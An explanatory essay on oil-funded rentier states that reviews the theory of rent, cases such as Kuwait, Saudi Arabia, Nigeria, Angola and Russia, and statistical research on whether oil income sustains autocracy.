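# Oil-funded states: what happens when governments need neither taxpayers nor large workforces

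## Oil-funded states and the idea of a natural experiment

An oil-funded state is one whose government gets most of its income from oil and gas rather than from taxing its people. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia are the usual examples, and Libya, Iran, Venezuela, Angola and Brunei have come close at various times. Most governments depend on taxing what their people earn, so they have an interest in keeping those people productive and reasonably cooperative. A government with enough oil depends on its people much less. For more than fifty years, scholars have asked what governments do when they don't need their people's taxes or work.

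Since 2025, several writers on AI have used these states as a model for governments that would get their income from AI instead of human labor. The comparison can be no better than the account of oil states it relies on, and specialists still dispute much of that account.

### Rent and the rentier state

The theory starts from *rent*, which in economics means income above what it takes to keep something in production. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, pumping and shipping it costs $15, including a normal return for investors. The other $55 is rent. If the price drops to $40, the rent drops to $25 and the well keeps running. Adam Smith had already observed that rent on land results from the price of what the land produces, while wages and profits help to set that price. A government can therefore take nearly all of the $55 without stopping the flow of oil. If it tried to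 take four fifths of everyone's wages, people would soon work less, hide their pay or leave.

A *rentier state* lives mainly on rents, usually from abroad. The term's modern meaning comes from Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy meant payments that foreign individuals, companies or governments made directly to the state. Oil interested him because its production had so little to do with the rest of the economy, and Iran gave up almost nothing else to pump it. Most of the essay concerned industrial development, but at the end Mahdavy observed that a government with this income could grow without taxing its citizens and so gained independence from them, including a greater capacity to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Much of the later literature on oil and politics develops this observation.

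The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi turned it into a definition. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave four marks of such a state:

- Rents predominate in the economy. (Every economy has some, so this is a matter of judgment.)
- The rent comes from abroad. Rent that a landlord collects from local farmers only moves money around inside a productive economy, whereas foreign rent can support a country that produces little else.
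- Few people take part in generating the rent, and everyone else is occupied with distributing or spending it.
- The government is the main recipient.

Beblawi used the condition that only a few people earn the income to exclude a country that lives off foreign tourists. Its beaches are natural and its customers are foreigners, but most of the population has to work to earn the money. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced and distributed the oil wealth, while oil supplied over 90 percent of budget revenue. Beblawi linked this to a distinction by his co-editor, the political economist Giacomo Luciani, between *productive* states, which live off a working economy at home, and *allocative* states, which mainly hand out money from abroad.

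Beblawi concluded that citizens who pay virtually no taxes make far fewer demands to take part in politics. Other writers of the period summarized this as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American colonists' slogan. Beblawi also assumed that life in such an economy creates a "rentier mentality", in which people stop connecting reward with work or risk.

None of this early work was a rigorous statistical test of the theory. Smith and Waldner note that the detailed country studies of the 1980s and 1990s did not compare rentier states with other states, and that nearly all their cases had been autocracies long before oil mattered. The studies mostly argued that oil made states stable, and even that claim needed qualification. Iran, the country that had prompted the theory, had a revolution in 1979 while oil money was pouring in. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained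 the Shah's fall partly by the fact that he did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class. Oil money had let him govern without such allies, which left him without their support when he needed it. Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist, argued that oil had helped to stabilize democracy in Venezuela for decades.

The phrase "resource curse" came later, from research on economic performance. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) traces its first appearance in print to the geographer Richard Auty, who used it in 1993 when studying the economies of countries that exported oil and minerals. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner gave the idea its best-known support when they found that countries that relied more on natural-resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Political scientists then adopted the phrase.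 The *political resource curse* is the claim that resource wealth, above all oil, makes government less democratic, less accountable or otherwise worse. This is a stronger claim than Mahdavy's, since a government can be independent of its citizens and still treat them well.

### Taxes, work and soldiers

A state may need its citizens to pay taxes, do the work that keeps the economy going, and fight. Oil affects these needs quite differently, but the phrase "not needing the people" combines them.

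Oil comes closest to removing the need for taxes. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, according to finance ministry accounts in Kuwait News' *المالية* (2026), Kuwait's government took in 16.45 billion dinars (about $53 billion), of which 13.6 billion, or 83 percent, came from oil. Its other income would have paid for about an eighth of its spending. Although oil revenue fell by almost 30 percent that year, spending rose by 2 percent. The deficit grew from about 1 billion dinars to over 7 billion, which the government could cover from savings and borrowing. A government that relied on taxes would have come under pressure to raise them or cut spending. The IMF (2026) has urged Kuwait to introduce a 5 percent value-added tax and extend its 15 percent corporate tax to all domestic companies, which gives an idea of how little the state taxes people now.

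Saudi Arabia has moved away from that pattern. *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the government expects total revenue of 1.191 trillion riyals (about $318 billion) in 2026. A third of this, 397 billion riyals, should come from taxes, according to *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the same budget. Non-oil income now covers 36 percent of Saudi spending, up from 17 percent before the reform program that began in 2016, according to *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The standard example of a state without taxpayers now has many, yet it has remained an absolute monarchy throughout. Ten years is probably too short to count this against the theory, but the Saudi case does not support a simple version in which taxes bring representation more or less automatically.

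Oil's effect on the need for labor is more complicated. The government needs few people to earn its revenue, but it still needs people to build houses, staff hospitals and drive trucks, and oil money lets it hire them from abroad. Most foreign workers in Kuwait have private-sector jobs, according to the World Bank, while the state employs citizens on better terms than the private sector offers. Salaries and subsidies together took 81.5 percent of Kuwaiti government spending in the 2025/26 accounts, and salaries alone took roughly 15 billion of the 23.6 billion dinars. The IMF recommends capping public hiring and gradually cutting the large pay premium over private jobs. That advice suggests that the government is not hiring because it is short of staff, and much of its payroll seems to be a way of distributing oil income.

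Saudi Arabia again looks less extreme on paper, with activities other than oil reaching a record 57.7 percent of its GDP in 2026. But that share rose partly because oil activity shrank, by 14.6 percent as of the third quarter. A good part of the "non-oil" economy also consists of firms that build and supply things for a government spending oil money.

Of a government's needs, oil removes the need for soldiers least reliably. Money buys weapons, and it can hire volunteers or foreigners. Saudi Arabia plans to spend about 263 billion riyals on its military in 2027, roughly 19 percent of the budget, and it fills its ranks without a draft. But Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait all began or resumed conscripting male citizens in the 2010s. Each could easily have paid for more recruits at the time, so these governments evidently wanted something from conscripts that they did not think money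 alone would supply.

Norway has a great deal of oil per person, but its government has kept all of these ties. It puts the state's oil income into an investment fund and spends a small part of the fund each year. It also taxes its citizens heavily, relies on most adults to work, and drafts women as well as men. Oil gives a government the option of not depending on its people, and much of the disagreement about oil states is about what determines whether a government takes that option.

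A government that relies on oil revenue instead of taxes becomes dependent in other ways. Kuwait's rulers can do without an income tax more easily than without tankers, foreign buyers and friendly navies. The World Bank expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 6.4 percent in 2026, assuming three months of restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which Gulf exports reach the ocean.

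### Measuring oil wealth

Comparing countries requires a measure of how much oil each one has, and the choice of measure can make an oil curse appear where none exists. *Oil abundance* is the value of oil and gas a country produces per person. *Oil dependence* is the share of its exports, GDP or state revenue that comes from oil and gas. Early statistical work mostly used dependence because the numbers were easy to get.

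Poverty can make a country look more dependent on oil when dependence is measured as oil exports divided by GDP. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and pump $10 billion worth of oil a year, so their oil abundance is the same, at $1,000 per person. The rich one has a GDP of $500 billion, burns $9 billion of its oil, and exports $1 billion, which is 0.2 percent of GDP. The poor one has a GDP of $20 billion, can afford to burn only $2 billion of its oil, and exports $8 billion, which is 40 percent of GDP. By this measure the poor country is two hundred times as dependent, because it exports more of its oil and has a smaller GDP.

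Ross (2015), in a later review with the same title, illustrates this with real countries. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria was the exporter because Americans were rich enough to consume all the oil they produced. (The United States has also become a large exporter since Congress lifted a ban on most crude exports at the end of 2015, but its exports are still small relative to its GDP, so the contrast in dependence holds.) A correlation between oil dependence and civil war may therefore only reflect the fact that poor countries have more civil wars. Corruption and conflict can also make a country more dependent on oil by driving out other industries.

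Abundance avoids most of this, and later studies have moved toward it. Its drawback for the question here is that Norway scores very high on it. The share of a government's income that comes from oil would bear most directly on whether it needs its people, but Ross describes government revenue from extraction as among the hardest figures to obtain. The money arrives as royalties, taxes, signing bonuses and transfers from state companies, sometimes into different accounts, and governments conceal part of it, for example by understating the value of fuel they sell cheaply at home. Ross also warns that, with so many resources, quantities and denominators to combine, it is easy to try different measures until one gives the desired result.

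### What an experiment would require

A *natural experiment* is a situation in which events outside a researcher's control divide cases into groups, roughly as a laboratory experiment would. Oil partly resembles one, because geology put it under some countries and not others millions of years before any of them had a government. If geology alone determined which states were funded by oil, comparing the two groups would show what happens to a state that stops needing its people.

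A natural experiment requires a treatment that some cases receive, an otherwise similar comparison group that does not receive it, and an assignment of the treatment that is unrelated to the outcome under study. A military draft lottery meets these conditions well, but oil meets them only in part.

Oil-funded states are an imperfect natural experiment because geology determines only where the oil is, while the theory is about governments that can ignore their taxpayers and workers. Whether oil leads to such a government depends partly on decisions about exploring, extracting, taxing and saving, which governments make for political reasons. Norway, for example, has a lot of oil, but its government still relies largely on taxpayers and workers. Oil also brings other influences, such as volatile prices and close attention from foreign powers, so even an unbiased estimate of its effect would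 not isolate the effect of a government not needing people.

Politics also affects how much oil a country finds and pumps, so oil is not assigned to countries at random. Skeptics worry that autocrats extract it faster, which would make oil look like a cause of autocracy when it is partly a result. Ross replies that the known bias runs the other way. Companies avoid badly governed countries, and rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometer as either the developing world or the former Soviet states. If oil did no political harm, the data should show troubled countries having less of it. This is a good answer to that particular worry, but Smith and Waldner still conclude that very few current studies have a research design that credibly deals with the problem.

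The natural experiment looks weakest in its comparison group. The states with the most oil per person include several small monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, and it is hard to say which oil-free country shows what Kuwait would have become without oil. These places had tribal societies, no large class of landlords or peasants, and very little state administration before the mid-twentieth century. Smith and Waldner add that the small Gulf principalities are a case of *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. If a larger neighbor had absorbed Kuwait or Qatar, as Ibn Saud absorbed the Hijaz in the 1920s, neither would appear in the data as a rich autocracy funded by oil. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a political resource curse, though they do not claim that oil has no effect. Ross's point about drilling does not help here,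 because the Gulf monarchies' ruling families were in place before drilling began.

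## How oil money reaches the ruler

Several parties take a share of the revenue from a barrel of oil before the government receives any, and the size of each share depends more on contracts and politics than on geology. The ruler may control only part of what the government receives. Where some of the money never enters the budget, the ruler may control more than the official accounts suggest.

### From the sale of a barrel to the treasury

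In the earlier example, a barrel sells for $70 and costs $15 to produce, leaving $55 of rent. Suppose a foreign company pumps it under a *production-sharing contract*. The company pays for the drilling, recovers its costs from the oil, pays royalties and tax, and splits the remaining "profit oil" with the state. The state's share goes to its *national oil company*, a state-owned company that produces or sells the country's oil. The tax rates and the split in this table are invented, but Nigerian law did let the national oil company keep 60 percent of the state's profit oil until February 2026.

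| Step | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Production costs, including a normal return | $15 | Foreign company |
| Royalty: 10 percent of the sale price | $7 | Treasury |
| Profit tax: 50 percent of the remaining $48 | $24 | Treasury |
| Company's sixth of the $24 of profit oil | $4 | Foreign company |
| State's $20 of profit oil: 60 percent kept back | $12 | National oil company |
| State's $20 of profit oil: 40 percent passed on | $8 | Treasury |

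The state takes $51 of the $55 in rent, but only $39 reaches the treasury, where a legislature or an auditor could follow it. Royalties are easier to check than profit taxes. Officials can calculate a royalty from the number of barrels exported and their price, but for a profit tax they also need to know the company's costs, which the company has an incentive to overstate. The rules also make government income swing more than the oil price. If the price fell 43 percent to $40, the treasury's income would fall 54 percent, from $39 to $18.

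Nigeria's deductions came from a 2021 petroleum law. According to State House's *President Tinubu Signs Executive Order for Direct Remittance of Oil and Gas* (2026), a statement from the Nigerian presidency, the national oil company NNPC kept 30 percent of the profit oil as a fee for managing the contracts and another 30 percent to explore for oil in new areas. The presidency said that these and smaller deductions diverted more than two thirds of what the treasury could have received. That figure is plausible for profit oil but probably not for all of the state's oil income, because the two big deductions did not apply to royalties or taxes.

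President Bola Tinubu ordered oil producers to pay the state's share directly into the account that Nigeria's federal, state and local governments divide among themselves. Olaoluwa, in *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu’s direct revenue remittance order*, reports record payments to all three levels of government afterwards, while NNPC ran short of cash and canceled foreign training for its staff. (War in the Gulf disrupted oil exports during the same months, so higher prices may explain part of the record.)

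Oil can also disappear before anyone taxes it. In a speech covered by allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), NNPC's chief executive said the recovery rate, roughly the share of crude sent to a terminal that arrives, averaged 98 percent across the company's five export terminals. At its lowest, the rate at the Bonny terminal had been about 1 percent.

In Saudi Arabia the money passes through fewer steps, because the state owns nearly all of Aramco, the company that produces the oil. Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* gives an average crude price of $69.20 a barrel and income of $187.4 billion after royalties but before income taxes. Of that, $94 billion went to income taxes and zakat, a religious levy. Aramco also paid $85.5 billion in dividends. Roughly $70 billion of the dividends would have gone to the government, which directly owns about 81.5 percent of the company, and another $14 billion or so to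 the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and its companies, which together own 16 percent. Outside shareholders got about $2 billion.

As the controlling owner, the government can also draw money out faster than the company earns it. In 2024 Aramco paid $124 billion in dividends on a net income of $106 billion.

### The Seven Sisters and the nationalizations

Until the 1970s, most oil-producing governments outside the West got a much smaller share. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) describes an industry controlled by a few Western companies, the "Seven Sisters", the forerunners of Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco, Gulf, BP and Shell. They held *concessions*, exclusive rights to the oil under a large area, often for decades. In nearly every exporting country, they owned or controlled the local firm that pumped the oil. They also ran almost all of the world's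 oil shipping and marketing, and colluded to manage supply.

The oil companies kept much of the rent through favorable contracts, and more of it through *transfer pricing*, the setting of prices for sales within one corporate group. Suppose a barrel cost 20 cents to produce and was worth $2.00, and the host government was entitled to half the profit. It should have received 90 cents. But the local subsidiary sold the barrel to its parent company, and the two could agree on a price of $1.40. The recorded profit was then $1.20, and the government received 60 cents, a third of the real profit instead of half.

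A government that objected could seize the wells, but it still needed tankers and customers. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951. The major companies boycotted Iranian oil, exports collapsed, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh.

By the early 1970s the governments had much more bargaining power, because demand was growing faster than new discoveries and the main exporters were negotiating together through OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, founded in 1960. Governments reopened old contracts, shrank concession areas, and raised their share of the profits. Nationalizations became more frequent through the 1960s and peaked between 1973 and 1976. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador set up new state companies to run the nationalized operations, while Iraq used existing ones that had been nearly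 dormant. Countries that did not expropriate any companies still got better terms, because the companies feared that they would.

In the early 1960s governments got about half of the profit on their oil. By 1974 expropriation had raised their share to 98 percent, according to an estimate that Andersen and Ross cite. The profits were growing too. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and if profit per barrel did the same, a government whose share rose from half to nearly all would have received almost eight times as much per barrel.

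This history supports Andersen and Ross's explanation of why, in their data, oil seems to hold back democracy only from about 1980. They admit they cannot prove the link without better records of nationalization. The takeovers and the price rises also came so close together that the effect of governments taking a larger share of oil income is hard to separate from the effect of that income growing.

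### National oil companies and money outside the budget

After the nationalizations, governments that had collected taxes and royalties from foreign companies could sell the oil themselves. By the early 2000s, national oil companies produced about three quarters of the world's oil, according to a figure cited in Treisman's *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* (2010). Andersen and Ross argue that many rulers used these companies to gain more control over patronage and to hide it.

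A national oil company is well suited to spending outside the budget because it holds the oil money before the treasury does. If a ministry builds a railway, the project normally appears in the budget, and legislators can ask what it cost and who got the contract. If the oil company pays for the railway out of oil sales and sends the treasury whatever remains, the budget shows neither the railway nor the income that paid for it.

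Angola's national oil company, Sonangol, spent oil revenue on the government's behalf, outside the budget, on a very large scale. In late 2009 the country obtained a loan program of about $1.4 billion from the IMF. Two years later, IMF staff reported that about $32 billion more had left the government's accounts between 2007 and 2010 than its records could explain, a gap equal to a quarter of Angola's annual GDP. According to Human Rights Watch (2011), $7.1 billion of this had gone into foreign escrow accounts in excess of what Angola's debt payments could explain, and the other $24.9 billion was still unexplained. The IMF (2012) then reported preliminary evidence that much of the gap came from Sonangol's unbudgeted spending.

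The government denied that any money was missing. According to a summary by SADOCC (2012), a documentation center on southern Africa, the government said Sonangol had kept oil revenue it owed to the budget and spent it on housing, railways and other infrastructure, with poor record-keeping. By spring 2012 the government had offered an explanation for $27.2 billion of a slightly revised total of $31.4 billion.

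An explanation in this sense could contain very little detail. In a letter to the head of the IMF, *July 11 Executive Board Meeting on Angola*, Human Rights Watch and two partner groups pointed out that $18.2 billion was classified as unrecorded Sonangol spending, but the government had not named a single project or disclosed who chose the projects, who built them or what each one cost. Sonangol had also continued the practice, "reimbursing" itself at least $7.7 billion from oil proceeds in the first ten months of 2011. The IMF noted that late transfers of oil revenue had put unexpected strain on the budget for much of that year.

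This shows that a government could spend a sum equal to a quarter of a year's GDP without its legislature, its creditors or perhaps its own finance ministry being able to trace it. It doesn't show how much money anyone stole, and some of the housing and railways certainly exist. The president also decided who ran Sonangol. In 2016 José Eduardo dos Santos, president since 1979, put his daughter Isabel in charge, and his successor dismissed her the next year.

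### The argument that ownership matters more than oil

The damage usually blamed on oil might come from state ownership of it. The political scientists Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal have made the fullest case for this view. In *Combating the Resource Curse* (2006), they observe that the usual remedies, such as savings funds and transparency rules, either need strong state institutions that most of these countries lack or assume state ownership and rely on outsiders to restrain the government. They argue that in some countries private ownership by citizens would work better because it would help create the missing institutions.

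In their account, a government that does not own the oil has to tax the people who do, and they can hide income because the government cannot easily tell how much they sell or what their costs are. The owners have sunk money into wells they cannot move, and they fear that the government will raise taxes or seize the wells once the oil flows. Both sides lose if owners hide income and put off investment while officials make arbitrary demands, so both have reason to bargain over a stable tax code and a tax office able to apply it. When the state owns the company, the minister and the company's managers usually owe their jobs to the same ruler. Vague rules suit all of them, and nobody outside the state has enough at stake to insist on better ones.

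Foreign private owners are likely to do less to strengthen institutions than domestic ones, because they can negotiate a special contract and take disputes to arbitration abroad. Their bargaining position also weakens once they have built their facilities, which specialists call the *obsolescing bargain*.

In *Oil is Not a Curse*, Jones Luong and Weinthal compare former Soviet republics that inherited similar institutions but took different paths with their oil and gas. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept state ownership and control. Azerbaijan kept ownership but let foreign companies run the main fields, Kazakhstan sold to foreigners, and Russia sold mostly to Russians.

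### Russia and the Yukos affair

Russia broke up its state oil industry in the 1990s. *Russia's 'Curse'*, a strongly pro-market article from the Gaidar Institute, recounts that managers took over Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, while Yukos, Sibneft and Sidanco went to outsiders. The state kept Rosneft, a weak company at the time. In one notorious set of sales, the government borrowed from well-connected banks in 1995 and put up company shares as security. When it did not repay, the banks sold the shares, largely to themselves, for a small fraction of what they were soon worth. The banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky got Yukos this way.

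For several years the new owners behaved much as the Seven Sisters had. They bought oil cheaply from their own subsidiaries and booked the profit in low-tax regions of Russia. Treisman notes that that decade's ad hoc bargaining between companies and the state was considered a scandal.

After a financial crisis in 1998 hurt both sides, they negotiated a new tax code, which fits Jones Luong and Weinthal's theory well. From 2002 a new extraction tax was based on the volume of oil pumped and the world price, so companies could no longer reduce it by selling oil cheaply to a sister company. Russia also built a general tax system, with income, payroll and value-added taxes. By 2007 oil and gas supplied about a third of the budget, compared with more than 70 percent in Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates.

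The theory explains what happened to the owners much less well. Khodorkovsky, by then the richest man in Russia, had been funding opposition parties and civil society groups. Police arrested him in October 2003, and a court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005. The tax authorities claimed more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos. At the end of 2004 the state auctioned the company's main production unit to an unknown firm, which Rosneft bought within days. Yukos had used aggressive tax schemes, but so had some rivals that survived. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded in 2014 that the state's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. State-controlled Gazprom bought Sibneft in 2005.

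Treisman, writing a few years later, thought that private ownership still mattered. Majority state-owned companies produced only 37 to 42 percent of Russia's oil in 2008, so the government still had to deal with private owners. These owners depended on friends in high office for protection, but he argued that a game with one weak side still differs from "a game with just one side", since rich owners could change their allegiance if the leadership weakened. Later events have weakened this argument. Rosneft bought another large producer, TNK-BP, in 2013, which probably raised the state's share above half, and no oil magnate has since challenged the Kremlin the way Khodorkovsky did.

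Treisman also cites research by Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, who found that governments expropriate oil companies more often when the oil price is high. This is a serious problem for the ownership argument, because if private ownership lasts only where courts can protect it or where the rent is too small to be worth seizing, then it is partly a result of the institutions it is supposed to create. Jones Luong and Weinthal do explain ownership as a choice driven by domestic politics, but a ruler who can choose private ownership can usually reverse it, as Russia did just as oil was becoming very profitable.

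The Kremlin could collect most of the new oil money without owning the oil. By the mid-2000s, Russia's extraction tax and export duty together took close to 90% of each additional dollar once the price passed $25 a barrel. Besides bringing in revenue, seizing Yukos removed a rival who could spend oil money on politics.

Oil can change a ruler's incentives only to the extent that the ruler controls the money, and legal ownership is a rough guide to who controls it. The Venezuelan state fully owned the national oil company from 1976, but for years the company's managers invested heavily abroad, partly to keep cash out of the government's reach. President Hugo Chávez took firm control of the company only after firing about 18,000 employees who had joined a strike in 2002–03.

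Oil production per person, the measure most recent studies prefer, does not capture these differences. The share of government revenue that comes from oil can also mislead. It overstates how much money Nigeria's president controls, because state and local governments receive a large part of the oil revenue, and it would have understated what Angola's president could spend through Sonangol.

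## Oil income and the survival of autocracies

Once governments controlled their oil money, autocrats could use it to stay in power. Researchers have tested whether they did so by looking at three outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- *Level of democracy* is a country's score on a scale, usually from the Polity project, which rates governments each year on how they choose their leaders and what limits those leaders' power.
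- *Transition to democracy* is the step from autocracy to democracy, which a country either takes in a given year or doesn't.
- *Regime durability* is how long a system of rule lasts before another replaces it, whether the new one is democratic or not.

In 1969, while Libya's oil income was growing fast, army officers under Muammar Qaddafi overthrew the king and began a dictatorship that lasted 42 years. Libya's level of democracy hardly changed and it made no transition to democracy, so autocracy survived by both of those measures, even though the king's oil-funded regime failed by the measure of durability.

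### The first statistical evidence

The modern debate began with a 2001 article by Michael Ross, which scholars had cited almost 4,000 times by the early 2020s. Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to predict each country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, from its situation five years earlier. The predictors were exports of oil and other fuels as a share of GDP, exports of other minerals, income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the earlier democracy score. Ross measured dependence on oil by dividing fuel exports by GDP, so a country could look oil-rich partly because it was poor.

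Oil exporters were less democratic than expected from the other predictors. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of oil. In the model, oil also did more harm in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that found a field worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which bring the state little rent and employ many people, showed no negative effect.

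Much of the effect Ross estimated for oil came from the Arabian Peninsula. When he gave its seven states their own baseline, the estimate fell by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant.

Ross proposed three mechanisms. In the *rentier effect*, low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for democracy, and the government uses its money to keep independent groups from forming. In the *repression effect*, oil revenue pays for stronger security forces. In the *modernization effect*, a country gets rich without its people moving into the industrial and service jobs that elsewhere gave workers the skills and independence to press for political rights.

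To test a mechanism, Ross added a measure of it to the regression and checked how much the oil estimate shrank. If oil harmed democracy only by keeping taxes low, controlling for taxes should have reduced the estimate to about zero. It shrank by 17 percent. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7 percent and military spending by 6 percent, while adding the number of soldiers made it slightly larger. The modernization test was even weaker, because only about 75 countries had usable data on jobs, and in that smaller group oil had no significant effect to begin with.

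Ross called these results suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. The measures were too crude for the small reductions to refute the mechanisms, but they left most of the link between oil and autocracy unexplained.

### Comparing countries with themselves

In a footnote to the same article, Ross reported that oil no longer had a significant effect when he reran the regression with country fixed effects. Researchers argued over this issue in the following decade.

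A regression with country fixed effects compares each country only with its own average, rather than with other countries. This matters because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in religion, history, climate and much else, and any of these could explain why one is a monarchy with real power and the other a democracy. Suppose a country averages 30 points on a 100-point democracy scale and $1,000 of oil income per person. The regression tests whether its score tends to fall below 30 after its oil income rises above $1,000. Anything about the country that stays the same is left out of this comparison, even if nobody has measured it.

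In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea of a resource curse by comparing each country with itself over time. Their data covered 168 countries, starting as early as 1800 and ending in 2006, and their main regression included 163 of them. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. In the main regression, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Figures from Andersen and Ross, who reproduced the result exactly, imply a long-run gain of about 0.6 points on a 100-point democracy scale for each additional $1,000 of oil income per person.

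Haber and Menaldo also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually to see whether democracy fell as resource income rose. It did in only eight, while in 19 democracy rose along with resource income, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of the 53.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has no control group. Suppose a country starts to pump oil and its democracy score rises from 20 to 30 over the next 25 years, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. The oil country looks "blessed" because its score rose by 10 points, but it is now 30 points behind the others, and oil may be the reason.

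Andersen and Ross show that the oil states on Haber and Menaldo's list became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but more slowly than other countries. However, the objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's main regression, because it included countries without oil. Andersen and Ross needed a different argument to explain that result.

### The divergence after 1980

They argued that a dataset starting in 1800 mostly covers years in which oil could not have helped autocracies survive. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the rent until the nationalizations of the 1970s. Averaging over two centuries would therefore hide an effect that began around 1980.

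Andersen and Ross checked this with Haber and Menaldo's own data. The table gives the chance that an autocracy became democratic in a given year.

| Years | Oil income that makes a country an "oil state" | States without oil | Oil states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | More than $100 per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | More than $100 per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | More than $500 per person | 1.66% | 1.90% |
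| 1981–2002 | More than $500 per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Up to 1980 the two groups democratized at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, countries without oil did so more than twice as often, and almost five times as often when only major producers count as oil states. These yearly differences add up. If the rates had held steady from 1981 to 2002, an autocracy without oil would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic at some point in those 22 years. The chance would have been 29 percent with more than $100 of oil per person and 15 percent with more than $500. (The figure for major producers probably rests on only a handful of transitions, since few autocracies produced that much.)

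The pattern also appeared in regressions with country fixed effects. Andersen and Ross changed Haber and Menaldo's model to let the effect of oil differ before and after 1980, and found that oil became significantly more harmful to democracy after that year. They also argued that the model's one-year lag between oil income and democracy was too short. Oil governments save in good years and borrow in bad ones, so citizens may not notice a drop in oil income for some time. With a five-year lag, the estimated effect was almost five times as large.

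The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. In one version of the model, a typical large difference in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered the democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980 and by 4.7 points with one in 1984. The estimates rise fairly smoothly to a peak in the mid-1980s and then decline. An analyst who tries enough years may find a break by chance, but chance doesn't usually produce this pattern.

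The peak came a decade after the nationalizations and just before the oil price collapsed in 1986. This timing fits better with the view that oil helped autocrats resist pressure once it arose than with the idea that oil money changed a country's politics as soon as the government received it. Autocrats faced such pressure in the 1980s and 1990s, when dictatorships were falling across Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa.

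But oil states might have missed that wave mainly because of where they were. The Soviet Union's retreat freed a group of countries that mostly had little oil, while the United States was protecting monarchies that had a lot of it. Andersen and Ross partly address this possibility with regressions that account for the spread of democracy within each region. When they instead measured how far each oil state lagged behind its neighbors without oil or other major resources, the effect of oil after 1980 was negative in all four tests and statistically significant in three. These tests can't rule out influences specific to one country, such as an American military base.

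Even if Andersen and Ross are right, oil has a minor influence on democracy worldwide. They estimate that it accounts for at most 0.34 percent of the variation in democracy within countries since 1945, and about 4.5 percent among oil-rich autocracies after 1984.

### Autocracies that stay autocratic

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy. The association was too large to dismiss, but it varied considerably between regions and with countries' institutions.

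Latin America is the clearest exception. Treisman cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors. Latin American dictatorships with oil were also more likely to democratize than those without it. A general theory of the oil curse has to explain why the effect would reverse there.

Pooling studies also does not remove the faults they share. Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop any year in which a country is missing a figure. Their samples therefore contain too few autocracies, the governments the theory is about.

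Most of this work measured the level of democracy, which may be the wrong outcome. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) argue that the theory predicted that oil would let rulers prevent or defeat pressure for change, not that it would make countries less democratic than they already were. A dictatorship's democracy score therefore doesn't have to fall for the theory to be right. The score can stay low for decades if the ruler faces no pressure, and may even rise for a while if the ruler briefly tolerates protests before crushing them. On their reading, the theory explains why autocracies last but not how they began.

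The same reasoning suggests that oil should do less harm where voters, courts and legislatures could hold the government to account before the oil money arrived. Wiens and colleagues tested both predictions on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They classified each country as a democracy or an autocracy in every year, and estimated the effect of oil separately for countries that had been democracies and those that had been autocracies the year before. Greater dependence on oil made autocracies less likely to become democratic, and the effect accumulated over time. Oil dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

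Wiens and colleagues' result for autocracies agrees with Andersen and Ross's, although it uses a different measure. They chose to measure dependence on oil, dividing the value of a country's oil production by its GDP. In their account, rulers accept limits on their power when they need money from people who could hide it or move it abroad, so the share of a ruler's income that comes from elsewhere is what matters. Of the two measures, dependence is better for studying governments that do not need their taxpayers, but it is also the one that poverty can distort.

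I put less weight on the result for democracies, if only because the data contain just 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, compared with 121 in the other direction.

Few of those democracies were major oil producers, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The data also stop in 2006, before Venezuela had fully become an autocracy.

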